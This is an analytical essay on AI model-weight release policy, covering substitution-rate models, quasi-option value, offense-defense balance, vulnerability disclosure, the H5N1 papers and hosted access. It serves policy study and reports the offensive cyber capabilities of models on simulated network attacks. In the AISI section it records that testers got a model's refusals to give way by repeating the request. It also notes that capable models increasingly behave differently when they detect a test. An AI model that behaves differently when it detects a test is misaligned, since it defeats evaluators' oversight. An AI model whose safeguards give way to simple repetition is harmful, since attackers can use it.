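Under controlled access, everyone else has to look for a substitute. Commey assumes that the time this takes follows an exponential distribution, so that a group which is still searching has the same chance of success next week however long it has searched already. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, it waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it has found one by time t is

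1 − e^(−λt).

His illustrative baseline rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 per year for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. A substitute only has to be adequate for a particular purpose, so a rival model might replace the withheld one for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion.

To compare the groups, Commey counts the years for which each has the capability and discounts later years at a rate ρ. A group that has it from the start gets 1/ρ discounted years of use. A group that first gets it at time T gets e^(−ρT)/ρ. For an exponential wait, the average value of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so the group's expected use under controlled access is

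λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Subtracting this from 1/ρ gives the amount of use that withholding takes away:

1/ρ − λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)) = 1 / (λ + ρ).

The faster a group finds substitutes for a withheld capability, the less it loses. Withholding therefore favours sophisticated adversaries over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. With Commey's baseline rates and discount rate of 0.35, the adversaries lose 0.77 discounted years of use and the defenders lose 0.95.

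Defenders can easily be the ones who find substitutes faster. In another of his examples, adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, 82% of the adversaries would still lack a substitute, compared with 22% of the defenders, so an immediate release would have added 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster, release can add more to them than to defenders if the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence.

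Opportunistic adversaries further complicate the argument for release. They have hardly any other way to get the capability, so nearly all the power a release gives them is new. Withholding may stop thousands of petty criminals even if it fails to stop a foreign intelligence service.

### When release becomes better than control

Commey next asks how quickly sophisticated adversaries must find substitutes before release does more good than controlled access. He uses a simple version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to the adversaries' capability. Let H be the total discounted harm that they would do if they had the capability from the start, and G the net gain from release if they would otherwise never get it. Under controlled access they would eventually do a share λ/(λ + ρ) of that harm anyway, where λ is now their rate of finding substitutes. The release does not add this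 share, so

net gain from release = G + H · λ/(λ + ρ).

Setting this to zero and writing θ for −G/H gives the threshold rate:

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

Suppose that a release would bring $80 million of gains to legitimate users and defenders, and that opportunistic attackers would use it to do $40 million of harm. Sophisticated adversaries would do $100 million of harm if they had the model from the start. If they had no other way to get the capability, release would lose $60 million, so θ is 0.6. With a discount rate of 0.35, the threshold is 0.525 per year, an average wait of 1.9 years. Controlled access is better than release only if the adversaries would take longer than that, on average, to get the capability another way. At Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, they would do $73 million of the harm even without release, and release would bring a net gain of $13 million.

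There may be no threshold. If opportunistic attackers did $100 million of harm instead of $40 million, release would cause a net loss of $20 million even if every sophisticated adversary already had a substitute. If the gains to legitimate users and defenders were $150 million, release would be better than withholding even if those adversaries had no substitute.

The result also depends on the discount rate ρ, which is high in Commey's baseline. If all the gains and harms in the example are steady yearly flows, the threshold λ* rises and falls with ρ, while θ doesn't change. At a discount rate of 5%, release becomes better than withholding once the adversaries' average wait for the capability is less than about 13 years. At that rate, a delay of a few years matters little compared with the long future in which they have the capability anyway. Someone who cares mainly about the next two years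 would value the same delay much more.

### Whether a defender-first window works

A defender-first window gives chosen defenders access to a model before the public. It gives them a head start only if they use it to put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. They may need more time than the window allows.

Commey assumes that defenders deploy their protection at a rate μ per year, again with an exponential wait. The chance density of deployment at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that the adversaries are still without a substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over a window of τ years gives the chance of a head start:

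μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second accounts for the window's limited length. Commey's baseline has μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, so with a one-year window the defenders' chance of winning is 0.725 × 0.968, or about 70%. In his case with slow deployment and fast substitution, μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, and the chance is only about 11%.

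| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | Chance with a one-year window | Chance with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 70% | 72% |
| 5 months | 3 months | 38% | 38% |
| 2 years | 13 months | 26% | 34% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 11% | 11% |

Slow defenders benefit a little from a longer window if adversaries are slow too. When adversaries need only three months on average, extending the window beyond a year adds almost nothing, because the race is nearly always over by then. Helping defenders deploy faster would do more. Commey therefore recommends tying the window to milestones such as tested patches.

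The formula describes a single deployment. It does not account for the possibility that protections fail or that defenders leak the model, so the real chance could be lower.

### Why the policy shares are not probabilities

A fuller version of Commey's model allows harm to grow more than proportionally with the gap between attackers and defenders. He ran it with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread over ranges he chose, and recorded which policy gave the highest welfare in each. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

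Safeguarded open weights won in 43.6% of the combinations, but this is not the probability that they are the right policy, because the inputs are illustrative and nobody knows how likely each combination is. The shares also depend on the ranges used for the inputs. Controlled access won in 7.7% of the combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them, nearly as often as safeguarded open weights (33.4%).

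Comparisons within the main set are more informative. Controlled access ranked first in 2.5% of the combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% when adversaries' substitution was in the slowest quarter to 12.9% when it was in the fastest. So the number of casual attackers a release would enable mattered more than how quickly sophisticated ones could find a substitute, at least over these ranges.

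Assumptions about benefits affected the results about as much as misuse did. In the baseline, safeguarded open weights bring more than four times the yearly benefit of controlled access, not counting any effect on attacks. Commey varied the size of this advantage but never removed it in the main set. The share of cases that controlled access won fell from 31.5% where the advantage was smallest to 6.5% where it was largest. If openness brings smaller benefits than he assumed, controlled access should win more often than in his headline figures.

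With all inputs at their baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year limit he set.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Nobody has measured the rates in Commey's model, but several organisations have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The most relevant figures for computer attacks come from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

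AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks that each require a specific skill, such as analysing a program or finding a flaw in a website. The easiest suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

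The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

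The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full attempt on the network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro's low cost there is less worrying because it did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model than Opus 4.5. But V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks, and on those where both models succeeded every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices and exclude an attacker's labour and other expenses. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the actual costs may differ.

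AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. This result is relevant to Commey's assumption that skilled users can remove default protections.

Estimates of general ability give a shorter lag. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of overall capability. Its earlier estimate was three months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The gap has still narrowed since 2024, when Epoch AI estimated it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, as cited in *Beyond the Binary*.

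Later results suggest that the lag in cyber capabilities did not keep shrinking. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The difference from AISI's figure may come from differences between the tests as much as from any change in the models. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but also that private ones may exaggerate it if the companies hosting the open-weight models run them badly, so even the direction of error in public tests is uncertain.

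### What the lag does and does not measure

A lag of this kind is the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model has matched. The wait for an open-weight equivalent of today's best closed model could be longer or shorter. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), for example, GLM-5.2 matches the score of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on an index of general ability, but the best closed model of the time is well ahead of both.

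In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability with two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI says its estimate of four to seven months does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 offers some early evidence. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in July 2026, shortly before the company published the weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out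 of ten, so K3 had matched Mythos Preview's ability to complete the attack but was less reliable than the best models.

Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in November 2026 the testing company Vals found a fairly small difference between an open-weight DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model that only approved customers could use. On two other simulated networks, the DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives and the OpenAI model about 81%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of the 31 objectives and the OpenAI model achieved 27. Meanwhile, closed models continued to advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved a new and better protected network in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

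Commey cautions that the lag between release dates differs from the time a particular attacker needs to find a substitute. A state agency that can steal weights may not have to wait for an open release. A small group may have to wait longer than the lag, because it also needs hardware to run the model. Moonshot AI, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running K3.

The lag can still give a rough idea of how much time a defender-first window provides. If adversaries needed 5.5 months on average, the middle of AISI's range, defenders who deploy in five months on average would have about a 53% chance of a head start in a one-year window, compared with about 17% for those who average two years.

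### When release is permanent

Withholding a model preserves the option to release it later, whereas a release cannot be undone. Platforms that host a released model can remove the file, which the *International AI Safety Report* judges sufficient to stop many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will still find a copy.

Arrow helped work out how such permanence should affect a decision. In 1974, he and the economist Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the development would be irreversible and the value of preserving the area was uncertain. They showed that if people will learn more later, developing now has an extra disadvantage, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks, because it gives up the chance to act on what they learn. They called the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value.

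A two-period example with invented figures shows how it can change a decision about release. A developer can publish a model now or wait a year. In the first year, publication would bring $20 million of benefit and no harm. After that, there is an 80% chance that the model proves safe and brings another $100 million, and a 20% chance that it proves dangerous and does $300 million of net harm. Tests will show which by the end of the first year. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, without discounting.

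| Choice | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 120 | −280 | 40 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait, then release regardless | 100 | −300 | 20 |

Releasing now has a positive expected value, so it passes a test that compares total benefit with total harm, but waiting is worth twice as much. If the developer waits, using the evidence rather than ignoring it adds $60 million, which is the quasi-option value. The developer gives up $20 million of benefit in the first year, so waiting is worth $40 million more than releasing now.

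The result holds only if release is permanent. If the developer could recall every copy, it could release now, collect the first year's $20 million whether or not the model proved dangerous, and withdraw it if it did. That would be worth $100 million, more than waiting.

The developer must also expect to learn something that could change its decision. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. If the tests in the example caught only half of the dangerous models and never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worth $50 million, still more than releasing now. If they caught fewer than a third, releasing now would be better. The tests may also become less informative over time, since the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the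 most capable models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test.

Commey assigns a fixed penalty to open release because it is permanent, but in his model the laboratory commits to a policy at the start and learns nothing afterwards. His results therefore omit quasi-option value, the benefit of delaying an irreversible decision to learn more first, and may understate the case for waiting when a laboratory expects good evidence soon.

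### How a short lag reduces the value of waiting

Waiting prevents harm only if nobody else releases the capability in the meantime. Suppose that, whatever the developer does, there is a probability r that a rival will publish an equivalent model by the end of the first year. If the rival does, the later benefits and harms occur anyway. Waiting is then worth

(1 − r) × 80 + r × 20 = 80 − 60r

in millions of dollars, while releasing now is still worth 40. Waiting is better if r is less than two-thirds. If r is 0.9, waiting is worth only $26 million, and the quasi-option value has fallen from $60 million to $6 million.

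The value of withholding depends on how long rivals take to catch up compared with how long it takes to gather evidence about the model's dangers. If rivals usually catch up in six months and the evidence takes two years, the developer will probably learn that the model is dangerous only after someone else has published one like it. If six weeks of testing would settle the question, a six-month lag preserves most of the quasi-option value of waiting. Even a short lag can therefore justify a short pause if the developer uses it to gather evidence.

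An average lag is a poor guide to r for an unusual advance. A developer whose model is far ahead of its rivals may have much longer than the four to seven months that AISI measured before others match it. This is also when the developer knows least about what attackers could do with the model.

The example also assumes that the developer's choice has no effect on the rival, which may be wrong. If a rival learns by distilling the developer's model, closing off access could lengthen the lag. A rival might also publish sooner to compete with an open release, or hold back if the leading developer does. In those cases r would be lower when the developer waits, and a developer who cited the current lag as a reason to release would understate what withholding can achieve.

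## When the same knowledge also serves defenders

The strongest objection to reversing Arrow's recommendation is that a developer who withholds a model while gathering evidence about its dangers also keeps it from people who could protect themselves with it. Protective uses of knowledge are nonrival too. For example, a published warning about how burglars open a common lock reaches every owner as easily as it reaches burglars, and owners who read it can replace the lock.

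### Adding the harm that defenders prevent

The earlier test for release compared nv, the total gain of n legitimate users, with mh, the total harm done by m attackers. Other attackers may already know the method. Let L be the harm they would do without a release, and s the share of all harm that defenders prevent because of the release. Harm is L if the holder withholds the method and (1 − s)(L + mh) if the holder publishes it, so

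net value of release = nv − mh + s(L + mh).

The last term is the value of protection. In the main example, legitimate users gain $100 million and the 100 new attackers do $200 million of harm, so release causes a net loss of $100 million when nobody can defend against them. If no one else knows the method, L is zero and release breaks even once defenders prevent half of the harm. If other attackers would do $100 million of harm anyway, L is $100 million and release breaks even once defenders prevent a third of the combined $300 million.

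When L is zero, publication helps defenders only against a danger it created. Protection then reduces the harm from release but can't justify publishing, since withholding the knowledge would have avoided that harm entirely. The defensive argument is strongest when attackers already have the knowledge and defenders don't.

Publication also outperforms withholding more easily than it outperforms screened access. Suppose publication lets defenders prevent 60% of the harm. The table compares publication with the earlier screen, which turns away 90% of attackers and 10% of legitimate users. Amounts are in millions of dollars, relative to withholding.

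| Harm from attackers who already know the method | Publication, 60% prevented | Screened access, 60% prevented | Screened access, 30% prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 82 | 76 |
| 100 | 80 | 142 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 620 | 682 | 376 |

Publication beats withholding in every row. It beats screening only in the last row, and only if the screen excludes enough defenders to halve the share of harm that defenders prevent. Most of the harm in that row comes from people whom no screen can stop, so reaching every defender matters more than keeping out 90 new attackers.

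### Copying a fix and installing it

The design of a fix is nonrival, but putting it in place usually takes rival resources. A software company can copy a patch for almost nothing, but each customer has to test and install it, and a customer such as a hospital may have machines it can't easily switch off. Similarly, any number of factories can use the formula for a vaccine, but each dose protects one person.

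How much the remaining gaps matter depends on what the attacker wants. If 99% of computers have the patch, thieves who target computers one at a time can rob only the remaining 1%, but an intruder who wants to enter a company's network may need just one unprotected machine. The weakest-link rule applies here too. If each of 100 machines independently has a 99% chance of being patched, the chance that all of them are patched is only about 37%.

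Installing patches also takes time. Suppose that half of the vulnerable computers install a patch within 45 days, and half of the rest install it in each 45-day period after that. After 180 days, one computer in 16 is still exposed, or 62,500 out of a million. EternalBlue caused most of its damage after Microsoft had released the patch, on computers that had not installed it.

Some fixes avoid the problem. When the owner of a website corrects its code, the correction protects every visitor at once.

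### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so research that helps attackers more may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

Publication adds little danger if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers may make the discovery themselves or learn it from one another. Researchers sometimes also argue that another group will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument. They want researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to adopt.

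Shevlane and Dafoe's rule conflicts with the marginal-harm approach, under which a rival's likely release lowers the value of waiting. Marginal harm is the better measure for a developer who has no influence over rivals. But if every laboratory reasons this way, each can justify publishing on the grounds that the others will, even when all of them would prefer that nobody did. A journal or regulator, whose policy covers the whole field, should therefore apply Shevlane and Dafoe's rule.

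Defenders, like attackers, might have acquired the knowledge without publication. Facebook employs many AI researchers, so it may well discover an important weakness in its own platform before attackers do, and would then learn nothing new from publication. A warning is also redundant if a technology has one obvious misuse. It is much more useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders don't know which one to repair.

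Both sides must also be able to understand and apply what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A state laboratory may fall outside this zone because it doesn't need the paper, and a petty criminal because he can't understand it. Who is in the zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight is most useful to highly capable groups that nearly discovered it themselves, finished code to less skilled groups, and trained weights to people who can't afford the training.

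Knowledge may also be easier to use for attack than for defense, or the reverse. Attackers can study the design of an attack-detection system to learn how to avoid it, but a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Defenders need a countermeasure that works and that they can afford to deploy widely. Publication can help by drawing more people into the search for one, but some weaknesses are so basic to a system that a small change can't remove them. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples differ widely on these points.

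| Published knowledge | Countermeasure | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates, or one change to a website |
| How to derive a building's master key | Replacing the master-key system | By hand, building by building |
| How to make a novel virus | A vaccine, if scientists can develop one | One person at a time |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost nothing protects against the bomb | Does not apply |

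In 2003, Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing weaknesses was normal in his field, where a patch usually follows. But mechanical locks can't be updated remotely, and Blaze acknowledged that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to replace the system.

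### Norms borrowed from software security

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were making a similar mistake. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published it to help people prepare defences. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them noted that researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

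Withholding details of a software flaw for a month makes sense if somebody can write a patch in that time. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits social habits rather than software, and that these habits are much harder to change. Shortly before their paper, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and deeply ingrained. Telling the public to distrust voices, or text, would burden everybody and might make them distrust true information too.

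Detecting AI-generated material is a possible defence, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt it is enough. When Grover's team filtered the model's articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

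Their argument is weaker for an AI model that finds flaws in software, because defenders can patch the flaws. But while a single published flaw is harmless once everyone has installed the patch, a published model isn't made safe by patching the flaws it has already found, because attackers can use it to find more.

### How long to keep a software flaw secret

Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes it after a protected period. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long that period should be. In their model, a social planner sets the disclosure date, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically takes longer than is best for society because its customers bear much of the damage, so the planner shortens the protected period to make the vendor hurry.

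In a simplified version with invented figures, a patch costs the vendor $9 million divided by the number of days allowed to prepare it, which is $300,000 for 30 days and $150,000 for 60. While the flaw is secret, attackers who found it themselves do $10,000 of damage a day. If the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready, attackers do $40,000 of damage a day. The vendor bears a quarter of the damage, and everyone installs the patch as soon as it is released.

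| Protected period | Vendor releases patch | Damage from attacks | Cost of patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | $1,200,000 | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 15 days | Day 30 | $750,000 | $300,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 45 days | Day 45 | $450,000 | $200,000 | $650,000 |
| No deadline | Day 60 | $600,000 | $150,000 | $750,000 |

With no deadline, the vendor bears only $2,500 of damage a day and takes 60 days. Under a 30-day deadline, disclosure after a missed date would raise that to $10,000 a day, so the vendor finishes on time to avoid it. A shorter deadline does more harm than good here, because the vendor still takes 30 days and attackers can read about the flaw before it is patched.

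Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch. Most patching begins within a week before or after disclosure. This fits the model but doesn't prove that deadlines made vendors work faster, because researchers and vendors often agree on a disclosure date.

Keeping a flaw secret is less useful once attackers know about it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing*, guidance from a centre that coordinates disclosures, therefore lists evidence of active exploitation among the reasons to publish early, along with a vendor's failure to respond.

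*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related result for updates, which also reveal flaws. In its model, a vendor releases an update, users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble, and a hacker tries to exploit whatever flaws remain. Disclosure can be optimal only if it costs the hacker little to search for a zero-day, a flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about. If the search is expensive, the update may reveal a flaw the hacker would not have found.

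### How attackers respond

Data on real attacks show that a patch can attract attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, although they gradually rose again. A likely explanation is that a patch for an unknown flaw reveals its existence to attackers, while a patch for a public flaw reveals little and protects those who install it.

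*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread to more targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. The harm may still have increased, because an attack in the first week is more likely to succeed than one six months later, when more computers have been patched.

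Full disclosure also had a larger effect when people were reporting many other flaws. Attackers may choose these periods, when security staff have too much to do.

Defenders are worst off when working attack code appears before the patch. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers exploited in 2019. In an article for SC Media, they reported that this is relatively rare but gives attackers a 47-day head start. The figure warrants some caution because Kenna sold software for managing such flaws and had an interest in the problem looking serious.

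### The H5N1 papers

Biological countermeasures usually take longer than a software patch. In late 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. One came from Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both described laboratory-modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets.

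In December the board advised the researchers to leave out key details because it worried that somebody could use them to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. Under this proposal for screened access, selected scientists would still have received the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant*.

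The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) changed its mind after a meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the recommendations in April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*.

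By then, the board had considered new and clarified information in the papers, the views of influenza experts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). It still saw a risk of misuse, but said the additional information had changed its "risk-benefit calculation", CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports.

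The case for publication depended on the threat from natural viruses as well as from human attackers. H5N1 was already circulating and might become transmissible between people without human intervention. In the formula, that possibility adds to L, the harm that withholding can't prevent. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he thought a better understanding of the public-health implications had influenced the board. The results might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early and act before it spread. Sharing them only with a short list of approved scientists might leave out the people who would see the strain first.

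The board's original worry still applied. Recognising a dangerous strain doesn't produce a vaccine, and manufacturing one for the whole world takes far longer than releasing a virus. A careful government might also learn most of what it needed from the conclusions, without the methods an attacker would want.

The board found that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that "would immediately enable misuse", according to a statement quoted by KFF. That test considers only immediate misuse, but the decision is permanent, and cheaper laboratory equipment may make the papers easier to misuse later. The vote is also only weak evidence that the December advice was wrong, because the board voted in March on revised papers.

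At the same time, the government introduced a policy requiring federal agencies to routinely review the risks of research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. Through these reviews, agencies can identify a problem before a paper is finished and the only decision left is whether to publish it.

### What happens when both sides invest more

The advantage of attackers or defenders may also change as both put in more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this with a model of software flaws. A program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random. A defender fixes every flaw it finds, so an attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. As long as neither side has found them all, the expected number is

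A × (N − D)/N.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides find the same number. The middle column of the table uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, which assumes that a fix reaches everyone. The last column instead assumes that 20% of computers never install patches, so each flaw that both sides find counts as a fifth of a usable flaw.

| Flaws found by each side | Usable if everyone installs patches | Usable if 20% never do |
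|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so greater effort by both gives attackers more to use. Later, defenders find nearly everything, and the attackers' discoveries stop being useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole border.

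Defenders win in the end only if they can protect every point and each protected point is safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, because interceptors surrounding a ship would get in each other's way. The last column shows that slow installation of patches causes a similar problem in software. Even after defenders have found all 100 flaws, attackers can use them all against a fifth of the computers.

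The model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, but in reality defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. However, the assumption that the two sides discover flaws independently is unfavourable to defenders. If both sides used the same tool and it always found the same flaws, attackers would never have a flaw that defenders had missed.

### AI models and the speed of patching

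In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe treated better tools for finding flaws as an increase in investment by both attackers and defenders. They thought the short-term effect was ambiguous, but that very good tools would eventually favour defenders. AISI's tests showed that open-weight AI models have since made such tools cheap to run.

Easier searching strengthens the case for disclosure in the model of updates and hackers, since attackers are more likely to find a flaw without being told about it. It also leaves defenders less time to respond. Suppose that defenders with early access to a closed model find a flaw and release a patch on the first day, and that installation follows the 45-day pattern described above. About 16% of the computers will still be exposed if an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, the short end of AISI's estimate, and about 4% if it appears after seven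 months, the long end.

Defenders will rarely have a patch on the first day, because people have to check each reported flaw and make sure the repair doesn't break anything else. If AI models report 100 real flaws a month to a team that can repair 20, the team will have a backlog of 480 after six months. An attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws before the team repairs them. Attackers also tend to exploit busy periods, which makes such a backlog more dangerous.

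AI models can also write patches, which would let the team repair more flaws each month. The models do less to speed up patching at a hospital that can update its scanners only when no patient needs them.

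## Hosted access: letting people use a capability without giving it to them

A hospital can use an AI model to check its scanners' software for flaws without having a copy of the model. With most knowledge, it is hard to allow use without giving the knowledge away. Arrow thought that using information productively tends to reveal it, so a firm that lets outsiders work with a secret process can expect to lose the secret. Hosting weakens the link between use and disclosure because the weights run on the provider's computers. The user sends a request over the internet and gets back only the output, such as a list of suspected flaws.

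Hosting makes a nonrival good excludable, because the provider can serve one customer and refuse another, or serve a customer today and stop next month. Hosted weights are therefore a club good, like a film in a cinema, except that the cinema audience sees the whole film and the provider's customers never receive the weights.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is an early statement of the idea. Its main example is GPT-3, a text-writing model that OpenAI let approved users reach through a web interface. Shevlane pointed out that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy, and a tool that they can use. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the file. Some laboratories that print DNA to order already work this way, screening each order and keeping the printer themselves.

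Shevlane argues for hosted access because partial disclosure of practical know-how has no "sweet spot" at which a reader knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. A government, by contrast, can publish some facts about its arsenal and withhold others. Microsoft researchers tried partial disclosure with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had a working chatbot.

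Shevlane divided the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the model or building their own version, since anyone who can retrain a copy can remove its safeguards. Developers can try to protect a copy that runs on the user's own machine, for example by encrypting it, but Shevlane thought this would be difficult and preferred hosting.

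### Admitting, limiting, monitoring and withdrawing

Anthropic's guide *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how these controls had developed by December 2026. People who want to use the company's models for security work with fewer restrictions choose which of three tiers to apply for.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
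| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malicious programs, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, including building tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must attest that it carries out background checks and supply evidence of its work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report.

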